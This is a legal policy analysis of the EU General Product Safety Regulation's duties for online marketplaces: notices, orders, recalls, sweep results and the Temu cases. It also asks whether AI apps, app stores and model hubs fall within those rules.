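# The EU's product safety duties for online marketplaces as a model for regulating AI distribution

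## How EU product safety law treats online marketplaces

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), better known as the General Product Safety Regulation or GPSR, sets safety rules for consumer goods and has applied since 13 December 2024. Article 22 requires online marketplaces such as Amazon, AliExpress and eBay to register, answer to authorities, remove dangerous listings on order and help with recalls, but it does not make them responsible for the safety of what other businesses sell through them. App stores and sites that host AI models also stand between makers and users, so the GPSR is an obvious possible precedent for regulating them. Whether it is a good one depends partly on why EU law separates the marketplace from the seller.

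### The general safety requirement

The GPSR is the EU's general law on the safety of non-food consumer products. Narrower EU laws cover toys, electrical equipment and many other categories, but according to recital 6 of the GPSR (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), legislators cannot practically write a law for every product that exists or may come to exist. The GPSR therefore applies in full to products with no sectoral law of their own, such as furniture and childcare articles. Where a sectoral law exists, it takes precedence over most of the GPSR's rules for manufacturers and sellers. The chapter on marketplaces mostly still applies, so a marketplace has much the same duties for a toy as for a sofa.

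The central rule, in Article 5, is that economic operators (the businesses in a product's supply chain) may place or make available on the market only safe products. "Placing" is the first supply of a product in the EU. "Making available" is any supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. A product is any item that is intended for consumers, or that they are likely to use under reasonably foreseeable conditions even if it is not intended for them. The Commission takes "any item" to include software, so under its interpretation an AI system supplied as software can be a product.

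A product is safe if, under normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with its use, and those risks are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety. A kitchen knife can therefore count as safe. Any product that does not meet this definition is dangerous, but the existence of a safer alternative is not enough to make a product dangerous. Health includes mental health. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), which do not bind the courts, tell businesses that a product's design and foreseen use should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep.

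National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules. They check products, order action against dangerous ones and warn each other through Safety Gate, the EU's alert system, which also has a public portal.

### Who has to sell only safe products

A business's duties depend on its role. For a child's high chair, the company that markets it under its own brand is the manufacturer, even if another firm built it. If the chair comes from outside the EU, the EU business that first puts it on the EU market is the importer. A shop that buys the chair from the importer and resells it is a distributor. A warehouse company that stores and dispatches the chair without owning it is a fulfilment service provider. All four are economic operators bound by Article 5.

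Their other duties differ. The manufacturer must analyse the chair's risks and draw up technical documentation before sale, and the importer must make sure this has happened. The distributor's task is lighter. Under Article 12, it must verify before selling the chair that the product carries an identifying number or similar mark, the names and contact details of the manufacturer and any importer, and the necessary instructions and safety information. Recital 32 limits this to factual verification, so the shop need not judge whether the instructions are adequate. But it may not sell the chair if it has reason to believe the chair is unsafe.

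The European Union regulation defines an online marketplace as an intermediary whose online interface allows consumers to conclude distance contracts with traders for the sale of products. A trader is any person or company acting for business or professional purposes, so a parent selling a used high chair to a neighbour is not one. The marketplace connects buyers and sellers, and it need not own or even see the products.

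A pure marketplace falls outside Article 5 because it is not an economic operator under the GPSR. The list of economic operators in Article 3 does not mention marketplaces. It ends with a catch-all for anyone else who has obligations under the GPSR "in relation to the manufacture of products or making them available", which might cover a marketplace if read alone. But the GPSR sets out the obligations of economic operators in Chapter III and those of marketplaces in Chapter IV, and under recital 46 a company that provides only online intermediation for a given product counts only as a marketplace for that product. The European Commission also treats the two as separate categories of business.

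### The hosting exemption

This separation stems largely from another law, the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which governs online intermediaries in general, from web hosts to social networks. Under the DSA, a marketplace is a host because it stores information supplied by traders, in the form of product listings.

Article 6 of the DSA exempts a host from liability for content its users store if the host has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal or, once it has that knowledge, acts expeditiously to remove the content or disable access to it. For damages claims, the host also loses the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent and did not act. "Illegal content" is a broad term, and recital 12 gives the sale of non-compliant products as one example, so an offer of a dangerous high chair is illegal content just as a post containing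 illegal hate speech is.

Hosts usually gain knowledge of illegal content through notices. They must let anyone report suspected illegal content, and a notice counts as knowledge of a specific item if a diligent host could identify the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. A notice that matches a listing to an official recall requires little examination, but a complaint that a chair "feels wobbly" might be true without showing whether the chair is legally dangerous.

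Article 8 of the Digital Services Act prohibits the EU and member states from imposing on intermediaries a general obligation to monitor the information they store or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Hosts may still look voluntarily, and under Article 7 they do not lose their exemption from liability solely because they do so in good faith and diligently.

The exemption does not apply when a user acts under the host's authority or control. It also does not protect a marketplace from liability under consumer protection law if the way it presents an offer would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace itself, or someone under its control, is the supplier. Courts and authorities can also order a host to end or prevent an infringement, whether or not the host already knew about it.

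Henna Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, pointed out that EU law has exempted online intermediaries since 2000 and that the DSA confirmed the rules while adding conditions for marketplaces. The basic exemption was therefore two decades old when legislators negotiated the GPSR.

### Why a marketplace is not simply a distributor

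The EU's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) does not treat online marketplaces as distributors, although its wording would almost allow it. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the manufacturer or importer, who makes a product available on the market, and recital 45 describes marketplaces as having "a crucial role in the supply chain".

The site would then have to verify every product before a trader could offer it, even without grounds for suspicion. Across millions of listings, that duty would be hard to distinguish from the general monitoring that Article 8 of the DSA rules out. Article 5 of the GPSR would cause a deeper problem because it requires that only safe products reach the market. A marketplace bound by it would be in breach whenever a trader sold a dangerous chair through the site, even if the site had no way of knowing, which is exactly when the hosting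 exemption protects it. Checking products would also be harder for a marketplace than for a shopkeeper, who can turn the chair over and read the label, because the marketplace may have only the photographs and text that the trader chose to upload.

These two designs conflict, and legislators could have resolved the conflict either way. The DSA applies without prejudice to EU product safety law (GPSR, recital 47), and the EU can write exceptions to its own regulations. *A New General Product Safety Regulation* (2022), by the European consumer organisations BEUC and ANEC, called for marketplaces to come under Article 5 with an "importer-like status". Marketplaces would then have had to conduct recalls and offer remedies whenever no other business in the supply chain acted or could be found. The groups objected that taking down a listing after the danger is known, perhaps after someone has been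 hurt, comes too late. They also acknowledged that none of the EU institutions then negotiating the law had proposed what they wanted.

Christine Riefa (2023), in *Unsafe and still online*, reached a similar view while the text was still under negotiation. Riefa, a law professor who had advised on the European Economic and Social Committee's opinion on the proposal, found it surprising that warehouses and dispatchers were added to the list of economic operators while marketplaces were left off. Riefa argued that putting marketplaces under Article 5 would give them a strong incentive to find and remove unsafe listings. The point is fair, because under the hosting exemption a marketplace that knows less about its listings has less to act on. But a marketplace responsible for every sale would also have reason to remove doubtful listings and turn away small traders whose goods are expensive to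 check.

The Commission had heard much of this disagreement before it drafted the law. The *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)346* (2021), which accompanied the proposal and is reproduced by EU Monitor, reports that marketplaces would accept some of their voluntary commitments becoming binding but did not favour going further. Those commitments came from the Product Safety Pledge, which several large sites had signed since 2018. Retailers said that marketplaces play a key role in the supply chain and should carry matching responsibilities. Consumer representatives and national authorities wanted stronger responsibilities throughout the chain.

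The final law falls between these positions, but closer to the marketplaces' own. It gives them binding duties but keeps them out of Article 5. Under recital 49, they should act "with due care" over safety-related content on their sites. Under recital 56, their obligations should not amount to general monitoring or require them to look for illegal sales. The duties concern the site's conduct, such as whether it has a contact point, obeys orders and deals with notices in time. A marketplace therefore breaks the GPSR if it ignores an order to remove a high chair, but not merely because it unknowingly listed a dangerous one. Compensation for injured buyers is a separate matter. Virkkunen noted that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, an online platform can be liable for damage from a defective product in certain conditions.

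### One company, several roles

A company's role depends on what it does for each product. The European Commission gives the example of a company that is a marketplace for products where it only connects buyers and traders, a fulfilment service provider for those whose fulfilment it handles, and a manufacturer for those it sells under its own name. The company could therefore have different duties for each of three high chairs that appear side by side in its search results.

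The threshold for fulfilment is fairly low. A company meets it by commercially offering at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching for goods it does not own. Ordinary postal and parcel services are excluded. A large site that stores and ships traders' stock is therefore an economic operator for that stock and subject to Article 5 in that role. Under Recital 46, a company's role is assessed case by case. This gives authorities some protection against a company that calls itself an intermediary while doing a seller's work, but it also means that shoppers and officials cannot tell the company's duties from the website's name.

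### How AI reaches its users

AI products reach users by several routes, not all of which involve an intermediary. The simplest is the developer's own service, such as a chatbot on its website. The model runs on servers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can change or withdraw it for everyone at once.

Traders also use ordinary online marketplaces to sell physical goods that contain AI, such as talking toys and cameras that recognise faces. The marketplace handles these listings as it would a listing for a high chair, even if the risk comes from the software.

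App stores, such as Apple's App Store and Google Play, distribute software to phones and other devices. A developer submits an app, the store reviews it against its own rules, and users install it from the store's page, often paying through the store as well. Unlike many marketplaces, the store therefore sees each product before the public does. However, it may see only a small part of the product, because many AI apps are little more than an interface to a model running on the developer's servers, and the developer can change that model without sending the store a new version of the app. If the store removes the app, the same service may still be available through a web browser.

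Model hubs are sites where users upload AI models for others to download or run. Hugging Face, the largest, held more than two million public models by early 2026; Civitai specialises in models that generate images. An upload usually consists of the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and a page describing what the model does and the terms for using it. Developers call such a model open-weight because anyone who downloads the parameters can run or change a copy on their own equipment. Many people upload derivative models, which they make by training an existing model further, compressing it to fit on smaller machines or merging it with another. The uploader may be a large technology company, a university laboratory or a hobbyist using a pseudonym, and most downloads are free.

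## What Article 22 requires and how well marketplaces comply

### Contacts, orders and notices

Article 22 of the EU regulation has twelve paragraphs, and the first three cover what a marketplace must have in place before any safety problem arises. Under paragraph 1, it must name a single electronic contact point for market surveillance authorities and register with the Safety Gate Portal, where authorities can look up that contact. Paragraph 2 requires a contact point through which consumers can quickly raise safety problems. Paragraph 3 requires internal processes for product safety but lets the company decide what form they take.

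Under paragraph 4, a national authority can order a marketplace to remove a listing for a dangerous product, disable access to it or display an explicit warning. The marketplace must act without undue delay, within two working days at most, and then tell the authority what it has done.

Removing one listing may achieve little if other traders sell the same item. Paragraph 5 therefore allows an order to cover all identical listings for a set period, with limits to prevent general monitoring. The marketplace searches only for the information identified in the order and need not judge whether another listing is dangerous. The search and removal must also be something reliable automated tools can do proportionately. A trader who changes the photograph and product name may well escape the search.

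Safety Gate alerts have less force than orders. Under paragraph 6, marketplaces must take alerts into account in their voluntary measures for finding dangerous products, and must report any action they take to the authority that raised the alert. A marketplace with no such measures has nothing to apply the alerts to. The European Commission encourages marketplaces to check products against the Safety Gate portal before they go on sale, but the GPSR does not require this.

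The DSA requires most larger marketplaces to make reasonable efforts to check at random whether official databases already list the products on offer as illegal. For product safety, paragraph 7 requires them to use at least Safety Gate. The check compares records and does not require marketplaces to inspect the products physically.

Paragraph 8 gives the marketplace three working days to process a notice that a product is unsafe. The marketplace must reach a decision in that time, which can be to leave the listing up. But if the notice makes the danger clear, a marketplace that does nothing risks losing the hosting exemption.

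### Information about products and traders

Paragraph 9 requires marketplaces to design their sites so that traders can provide certain information and shoppers can easily find it on the listing. The information is the manufacturer's name and contact details, a picture of the product and other details that identify it, and any safety warnings in a language that consumers understand. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the listing must also name a "responsible person", an EU-based business that keeps the product's safety paperwork available and deals with authorities.

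Under paragraph 10, the internal processes must let traders submit this information and certify that they will offer only products that comply with the GPSR. This certification is the trader's own promise, and Article 22 does not require the marketplace to check it. If a trader frequently offers non-compliant products, paragraph 11 requires the marketplace to issue a warning and then suspend the trader for a reasonable period, but the GPSR does not define "frequently" or "reasonable".

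According to the European Commission, micro and small firms (broadly, those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets) do not have to carry out the random checks, suspend repeat offenders or design their listings to display the required information. This exemption ends if the Commission designates the site as a very large online platform, a DSA category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Exempt marketplaces must still answer orders and notices on time and give traders a way to submit safety information.

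### Recalls, accidents and data

Paragraph 12 of Article 22, the longest, requires marketplaces to cooperate with authorities, traders and businesses in the supply chain. A marketplace that knows of a recall must notify affected buyers directly and publish the recall on its site. It must also tell the relevant business when it removes a listing, and it may not obstruct a recall.

Other duties give authorities information they could not easily get themselves. The marketplace must report dangerous products it knows were on its site, as well as accidents that harmed a consumer or revealed a serious risk. It must answer requests for data that help trace a product's supply chain, and share information about removed offers with law enforcement agencies. Authorities can also run their own search tools on the site. If the marketplace blocks automated data collection, it must allow it for safety purposes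 when an authority makes a reasoned request.

### One high chair, from accident to recall

To see how the duties fit together, suppose a trader outside the EU sells a folding high chair through a large marketplace. On a Monday, a parent sends the marketplace a notice with a link to the listing, reporting that the tray latch gave way and the child fell and broke a wrist.

The day of receipt doesn't count, so the marketplace has until Thursday to process the notice. It must also inform the trader and the manufacturer, and report the accident to the authorities through the Safety Business Gateway, the reporting channel for businesses. The GPSR requires these other steps "without delay" or "without undue delay" but sets no number of days.

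The authority then investigates, with no deadline, and may buy a chair and test the latch. Suppose that on a Monday four weeks after the parent's notice, it concludes that the chair presents a serious risk and orders the marketplace to remove the listing and all identical ones. The marketplace must do so by Wednesday. The authority has four working days, until Friday, to enter its measure in Safety Gate. The Commission then has four more working days, until the following Thursday, to check the entry and send it to the other member states.

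Buyers learn of the danger through a recall, which the manufacturer can start or the authority can order. Once the marketplace knows of the recall, it must without undue delay use its customer data to contact every affected buyer it can identify. The notice must carry the heading "Product safety recall", describe the hazard and tell people to stop using the chair. It may not play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary".

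The business responsible for the recall must normally offer buyers a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. A marketplace acting as an intermediary does not have to offer any of these. If the manufacturer does not respond, buyers may receive the recall warning but no remedy, unless they can claim from the trader.

The marketplace's two fixed deadlines total five working days, but the chair could stay on sale throughout the four-week investigation if the marketplace decided that the parent's notice did not justify removing it.

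### What the sweeps found

Sweeps are coordinated checks in which authorities from several countries look at the same kind of product. The first one under the GPSR took place in spring 2025, and the European Commission's *Summary results of the first product safety sweep* details its findings. The second ran from May to July, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană* (2026), a report from Romania. The Commission and national authorities announced its results on 7 September 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026).

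| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Childcare articles | Childcare and gym products |
| Listings checked | 1,741 | Nearly 1,700 |
| Marketplaces checked | 47 | 35 |
| Marketplaces registered, with a contact for authorities | 53% | 91% |
| Marketplaces with a contact for consumers | 64% | 100% |
| Listings with all the required details checked | 52% at most | 58% |
| Orders sent to marketplaces | 252 | 560 |

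In 2026, 42% of listings lacked at least one of the three details checked: the manufacturer, the EU responsible person and the product's identity. According to the 2025 summary, 52% of listings had full manufacturer details, 68% had full details of the responsible person and 95% identified the product properly, so no more than 52% can have had all three.

That suggests some improvement, but the two samples are only loosely comparable. The second sweep covered fewer marketplaces and added a product category. The mix of large and small sites matters more. In 2025, the five very large platforms (AliExpress, Amazon, Shein, Temu and Zalando) accounted for 69% of the listings. Full manufacturer details appeared on 65% of their listings, compared with 24% on smaller sites. If the large platforms' share of the sample had risen to about 83%, the overall figure would have gone from 52% to 58% without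 any site changing its behaviour.

A change in the sample is less likely to explain the rise in registration. Even if authorities had dropped twelve unregistered marketplaces from the 2025 sample, the rate would have risen only to 71%. They may have chosen an entirely different set of sites, but registration was also growing outside the sample. More than 1,200 marketplaces had registered by the end of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products* (2026). Registration is the easiest duty to meet, because a company registers only once, whereas complete listings depend on thousands of traders.

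Marketplaces had responded to 79% of the 2025 orders by the time the European Commission wrote its summary. According to the Commission, very large platforms responded to 66% of orders within two working days, and smaller sites to 70%. About a third of orders therefore went unanswered in that time, but not all of these cases breached paragraph 4, since some orders concerned missing information rather than dangerous products. In ten cases, a product or listing reappeared after the marketplace had removed it.

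### Complete listings and safe products

A sweep of this kind checks what a listing displays, so it can pass a dangerous high chair and flag a safe one whose listing lacks the manufacturer's email address. Authorities need the information in a listing to find the business behind a product, but it can be false. In 2025, some authorities found listings whose responsible person did not exist, or was a real business that did not know a trader had named it.

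Testing products reveals hazards, such as toxic substances in toys, that no check of a listing could find. In *Online platforms often lack essential information*, Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre reports that it examined 50 listings for children's furniture on five sites during the 2025 sweep and found 36 non-compliant. Separately, it tested 130 samples of various products bought from platforms based outside the EU and found 56% of them unsafe. Among the children's products, 67% were unsafe. Authorities often choose products that they already suspect, so these test results should not be taken as the rate of unsafe products in online shopping generally.

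The sweeps do provide some direct evidence about safety where an authority has already identified a product as dangerous. In 2025, authorities found 16 offers of products that were already in Safety Gate. That is under 1% of the listings, but marketplaces should find these the easiest to catch. The Commission's automated search tool also scanned more than 1.6 million websites in 2025 and found over 20,800 products already listed in Safety Gate (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). Not all of those websites were marketplaces, but the result shows how often dangerous products stay on sale after an official alert.

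### The Temu cases

The largest penalty over unsafe products on a marketplace came under the DSA rather than the GPSR. On 28 May 2026, the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-founded marketplace, €200 million. *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) describes this as the largest DSA fine up to that point, ahead of X's €120 million fine in December 2025.

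The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal products. Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own site, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission had such evidence from test purchases. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a very high percentage of the chargers bought failed basic electrical safety tests and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks.

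After the fine, Temu had until 28 August to submit a plan for correcting its assessment, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). A board of national regulators then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission had a further month to decide. Temu can face periodic penalty payments if it does not comply.

In a second case, the Commission reached the preliminary view on 17 November 2026 that Temu's measures against illegal products were inadequate. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* lists weak product controls, weak content moderation and ineffective sanctions against sellers.

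According to Rijo, Temu required test reports for only a very small share of products and often did not check those it received. It classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks. It moderated products mainly by the information in their listings, and when it closed a store, the trader could keep selling through others. The Commission has published no figures for these failings, and Temu can reply before any decision. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine Temu up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

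Only one of these criticisms corresponds closely to a duty in Article 22. Paragraph 11 requires marketplaces to suspend traders, so closing one of a trader's several stores would probably not be enough. But no paragraph requires marketplaces to collect test reports or inspect products. A very large platform could therefore meet every duty in Article 22 and still break the DSA, which requires effective measures against the risk and leaves the company to work out what those are.

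### Which law drives compliance

The two laws also differ in who enforces them. The Commission enforces the DSA's systemic-risk rules. Under Article 44 of the GPSR, each member state sets its own penalties for breaches of Article 22, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so a marketplace that ignores the same order in two countries may face different fines.

The sweeps suggest that the GPSR and the DSA play different roles. Registration with Safety Gate, a GPSR duty, became far more common while national authorities were checking sites and sending orders. That pressure may be enough for simple steps that an official can verify from a desk. Checking the products themselves takes much more work, and the strongest public pressure to do it has come from the DSA.

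That pressure applies only to very large platforms. They did much better than smaller sites on product information in 2025, which is weak evidence that the threat of DSA fines improves compliance. Large companies also have more staff and better software, and some of the smaller sites may have been exempt from the duty to design their listings around this information. For a medium-sized marketplace, national enforcement of the GPSR matters much more. The regulation requires the Commission to evaluate whether national penalties deter breaches, but not until December 2029.

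### The dispute over liability

Most of the argument about whether these duties go far enough predates the final law. BEUC and ANEC called for marketplaces to have a status similar to that of importers, while marketplaces opposed going beyond their voluntary commitments. Neither side could yet point to results. The marketplaces were in effect arguing that an intermediary's duties should match what it can see and control.

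BEUC has repeated its demand since the law took effect. Its director general, Agustín Reyna, told Euronews (2026) that dangerous toys, cosmetics and chargers were still entering Europe, often with no responsible person in practice. Reyna argued that marketplaces should become liable when no one else ensures consumers' safety. BEUC (2026) also called marketplaces' current responsibilities unclear and said the requirement for a representative in the EU does not work in practice.

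The false names found in the 2025 sweep support that last complaint. If the manufacturer is abroad and the responsible person does not exist, an injured buyer may have nobody within reach to claim from, even if the marketplace removes the listing quickly. Making the marketplace liable in such cases would give it a reason to check the name before the sale. A narrower rule could achieve much of the same effect by requiring the marketplace to confirm with the named business that it has accepted the role. This would fit the industry's argument better, since a marketplace can verify an address far more easily than the strength of a latch. But if the confirmed responsible person later went bankrupt, only marketplace liability or some form of insurance would help the injured buyer.

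### The import reform

The Commission may reopen the question. In September 2026 it was preparing a law against non-compliant imports, as Euronews reported in *EU Commission eyes major import overhaul* (2026). The draft included liability for online marketplaces, centralised enforcement and a new fee to fund market surveillance.

The plan was still a draft at that stage, and the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to any proposal. The plan overlaps with the European Product Act. BEUC had expected the Commission to present that act the same month, with an EU market surveillance authority as one option. BEUC's *Towards the EU Product Act* (2026), a checklist of recommendations, describes the act as still to come.

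Centralised enforcement would address the GPSR's reliance on national penalties without changing marketplaces' duties. Most of Article 22 could also stay as it is if marketplaces were made liable only when no other business could be found. But if they were liable for every unsafe product, they would have much the same responsibility as sellers, whom the GPSR now treats separately.

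## Which AI products, app stores and model hubs are already covered

Article 22 applies to an intermediary when the items it offers are products and its site is an online marketplace for them. The definition of a marketplace excludes more AI than the definition of a product does, though lawyers have argued mostly about whether software is a product.

### Software and chatbots as products

According to the law firm Cooley, in *European Commission* (2024), Commission officials said for months that standalone software fell under the GPSR before they put it in writing. They did so in November 2024, in the European Commission's *EU General Product Safety Regulation Frequently asked questions (FAQ)*, which applies the GPSR to digital products, "including software". In guidelines issued a year later, the Commission names apps and chatbots. It also tells businesses that a product's design should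 not create risks for consumers' cognitive abilities, a concern more relevant to chatbots than to physical products such as high chairs.

None of this binds a court. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software* describes an earlier consensus that the GPSR covered software only as a component affecting the safety of a physical product. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, calls the inclusion of pure software "questionable in view of the legislative process". During that process, the technology-industry blog Project DISCO reported that some lawmakers in the Council and the Parliament were considering extending the regulation to intangible items. The blog opposed the extension because it would go far beyond the Commission's proposal. The final definition of a product covers "any item" and does not mention software, although the same article of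 the regulation uses the word when it defines an online interface. Critics can therefore read the omission as a refusal to extend the regulation to pure software.

Some of the duties also fit software badly. A downloaded app has no physical surface or packaging to label, but according to the FAQ, manufacturers cannot rely on a digital label alone. They must put the required information on the product or, if that is impossible, on its packaging or in an accompanying document.

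Other parts of the European Union regulation support the Commission's position. Article 6 requires safety assessments to consider, where relevant, a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" and separate items that change how the product works. But this wording would also make sense if the law covered only devices and the software that runs them.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a later EU cybersecurity law for digital products, provides better evidence. It covers any "software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions", according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Its Article 11, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 11 General product safety*, applies the GPSR's main duties for manufacturers and sellers to these products for risks that the Act does not cover. That article would have no effect on standalone software if the GPSR could not apply to it. Most of the Act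 applies only from December 2027, but its wording suggests that legislators already assumed software could be a product under the GPSR.

Project DISCO also argued that an app is very unlikely to injure anyone or damage property. That is true of most apps, but it leaves out mental health, which recital 23 of the GPSR lists among the risks of digitally connected products, especially for children. A companion chatbot, for example, could harm a child's mental health.

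### When a chatbot is a service

The GPSR does not cover services themselves, but under recital 17 it covers products that consumers receive or are directly exposed to during a service. The Commission's examples include a rented bicycle, a gym machine that the customer operates and the ink in a tattoo studio.

An app that the user installs is fairly easy to classify as a product. A chatbot used in a web browser is harder to classify, because the user receives only answers from the developer's servers. The guidelines list chatbots as products without distinguishing installed ones from those used in a browser.

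The gym example is one argument for including the browser version, since the user operates the company's machine on what amounts to the company's premises. Another is that the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a product includes remote processing that the manufacturer designs and the product needs to perform one of its functions, so an app and the model behind it count as one product. But if every interactive website were a machine that visitors operate, the exclusion for services would exclude little online. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The answer matters less for intermediaries than for developers, because a browser chatbot usually reaches its users without a store or a hub.

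### AI that other safety laws regulate

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. Under *Recital 166* of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the GPSR "would apply as a safety net" for other AI systems "related to products". That phrase could refer only to AI inside a device, so the recital does not prove that a standalone chatbot is a product. The Commission's guidelines similarly apply the GPSR to the safety risks of low-risk AI products, and to the self-learning features of household electrical devices if the sectoral law does not deal with them.

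The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the AI Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under sectoral safety laws. The GPSR applies except where EU law has specific provisions with the same objective, so a consumer product whose AI Act requirements do not yet apply may still have to meet the general safety requirement, although recital 166 does not address this case.

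Marketplaces have much the same duties whichever law governs the product, because Article 2(1) of the GPSR does not exclude products under sectoral law from the marketplace chapter. The AI Act probably counts as sectoral law, because the GPSR defines the term partly by reference to the Market Surveillance Regulation, which gives authorities many of their powers over products. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that Article 74(1) of the AI Act applies that regulation to all AI systems the Act covers. A manufacturer of an AI product may therefore have to work out which of several laws applies to each risk, while the marketplace follows Article 22 in any case.

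### Five cases

The table applies the GPSR's definition of a marketplace to five ways of supplying AI. The definition requires an intermediary, a consumer, a trader and the sale of a product through a distance contract. A distance contract is one that the trader and consumer make remotely under an organised scheme, such as an online checkout.

| | Product? | Trader? | Sale? | Does Article 22 apply to the site for this item? |
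|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy on a shopping site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (settled) |
| Paid chatbot app in an app store | Yes, in the Commission's view | Yes | Probably | Probably (inference) |
| Free app in an app store | Yes, in the Commission's view | Usually | No, unless users buy something in the app | Probably not (inference) |
| Company's free open-weight model on a hub | Probably | Yes | No | Probably not (inference) |
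| Hobbyist's free upload to a hub | Doubtful | No | No | No (clear from the text) |

The toy is clearly covered if the seller is a trader. Toy safety law covers many of its hazards, but according to the Commission's FAQ, the GPSR can still apply to new technology that toy law does not address. The marketplace has to follow Article 22 whether the danger comes from a loose battery or from what the toy says to a child.

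#### Paid apps

A paid chatbot app meets most of the definition. App stores are intermediaries for other companies' apps, and in April 2023 the Commission designated the App Store a very large online platform, a status only hosting services can receive, according to Apple's *App Store Risk Assessment Report* (2023). The developers are traders. Apple treats anyone who charges for an app or for purchases inside it as a trader, whatever their size, and in February 2025 it removed apps in the EU that lacked the required contact details, MacRumors reported in *Apps That Didn't Add 'Trader' Contact Info in the EU Removed* (2025). Apple was following a DSA rule that applies to platforms where consumers conclude distance contracts with traders.

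The remaining question is whether supplying an app counts as a sale, since users normally pay for a licence and do not own the software. The GPSR takes its definition of a distance contract from the Consumer Rights Directive, which uses "sales contract" only for physical goods. But the GPSR does not adopt the directive's definition of "sales contract", and the Court of Justice has read "sale" more broadly in another context. In *The Software Incubator* (2021), it held that supplying software by download, for a fee and with a permanent licence, can be a sale of goods under the EU's directive on commercial agents. A one-off purchase fits that ruling well, but the monthly subscriptions that many chatbot developers use fit it less well. Still, if software is a product, it would be strange for "the sale of products" to exclude the usual way of paying for it.

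There is little official guidance on app stores. Cooley understood the Commission to believe that a store could be either a marketplace or an economic operator, depending on how involved it was in supplying the app. This second-hand account predates the guidelines, whose section on marketplaces does not mention app stores.

The closest official guidance concerns medical apps. It comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), which is made up of member states' representatives and chaired by the Commission. The guidance is not binding and does not represent the Commission's position. Under the guidance, a store that offers only other companies' medical apps is an intermediary and may be an online marketplace. It is not a distributor, because the manufacturer supplies the app to the user. The store becomes a distributor or importer if it supplies the app itself, for example by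 transferring ownership or another right to the user. The MDCG was applying medical device law and the DSA, so it did not have to decide whether a download is a sale under the GPSR.

#### Free apps

The GPSR's definition of a product includes items supplied "whether for consideration or not", and its definition of making a product available also includes free supply. Its definition of a marketplace, however, requires contracts "for the sale of products". The difference is probably deliberate, since the drafters addressed free items twice in the same article. A free chatbot app can therefore be a dangerous product, and its developer can have a manufacturer's duties, but the store has no Article 22 duties for it.

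An app store lets consumers buy some apps, so an authority could argue that the whole store is a marketplace, with duties for everything it lists, including free apps. Article 3 of the GPSR gives this argument some support because it defines a marketplace provider by what its interface allows. Recital 46 supports the opposite view, since it determines a company's role separately for each product. The recital's approach is probably the better guide, but no provision explicitly covers free items listed beside paid ones.

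If users can buy a subscription inside a free app, the case for finding a sale is much the same as for a paid app. Other free apps earn money from personal data. EU consumer law treats some of these arrangements as contracts even though users pay no money, which could satisfy the requirement for a distance contract but does not make them sales.

#### Models on a hub

A company that uploads an open-weight model is a trader, and the hub that stores the files is an intermediary. The model can be a product even if the company intended it for developers, because the definition includes items that consumers are reasonably likely to use. Simple desktop programs can now run many downloaded models, so consumer use is realistic for the smaller ones. Accepting the licence may create a contract, but a free download is not a sale, so on the ordinary meaning of the words the hub is not a marketplace for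 that model. If the download were paid, the hub's position would be much closer to that of an app store.

The company may still have duties of its own. It is the model's manufacturer if it supplies the model commercially and directs its offer at consumers in the EU. Under recital 21, it is not enough that a website is accessible from the EU, and authorities should look at factors such as languages, currency and delivery areas. It is hard to prove that a free download in English is directed at EU consumers, because there is no price or delivery address to examine. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become a manufacturer too. Under recital 35, a digital change creates a new product with a new manufacturer if the original risk assessment did not foresee the change and it might make the product unsafe.

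A hub offering free models falls outside the marketplace definition, so it cannot rely on recital 46, which keeps a pure marketplace from counting as a distributor. An authority might therefore claim that the hub is a distributor because it makes products available, even free of charge, and that it has the heavier duty to supply only safe ones. The MDCG's reasoning suggests that this claim should fail because the uploader supplies the model and the hub only stores it. Such a duty would also be hard to reconcile with the hosting exemption.

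Someone who shares a model as a hobby is not a trader and does not supply it in the course of a commercial activity, so the model is probably not on the market in the legal sense. According to the Commission, purely consumer-to-consumer transactions fall outside the GPSR. An uploader who regularly charges for models may become a trader, but a pseudonymous account can make it difficult for the hub or an authority to tell whether this has happened.

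### Other EU duties on app stores and hubs

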